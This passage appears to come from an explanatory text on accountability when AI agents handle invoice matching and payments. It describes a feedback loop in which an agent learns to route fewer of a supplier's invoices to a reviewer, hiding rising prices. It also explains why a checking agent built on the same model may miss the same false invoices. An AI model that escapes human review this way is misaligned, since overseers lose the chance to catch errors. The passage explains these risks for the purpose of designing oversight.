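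People can be part of such effects too. If the matching agent learns from the reviewer's decisions, the two form the kind of loop that Tibebu and Shemtaga describe. On busy Fridays she approves nearly everything from a familiar supplier. The agent learns to treat these invoices as normal and sends her fewer of them, so she has fewer chances to notice that the supplier's prices have gradually risen. It would be hard to say which of these decisions was the mistake.

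The team can add a row for handovers and make the finance manager answer for it. He could compare the total paid each day with the total invoiced, which would reveal the double payment but not the rising prices. A third agent could check the other two, but if it runs on the same model as the matching agent, it may well miss the same false invoices. If these two agents each miss 5% of false invoices, they will both miss only one in 400 if their mistakes are unrelated, but could both miss as many as one in 20 if they make the same mistakes.
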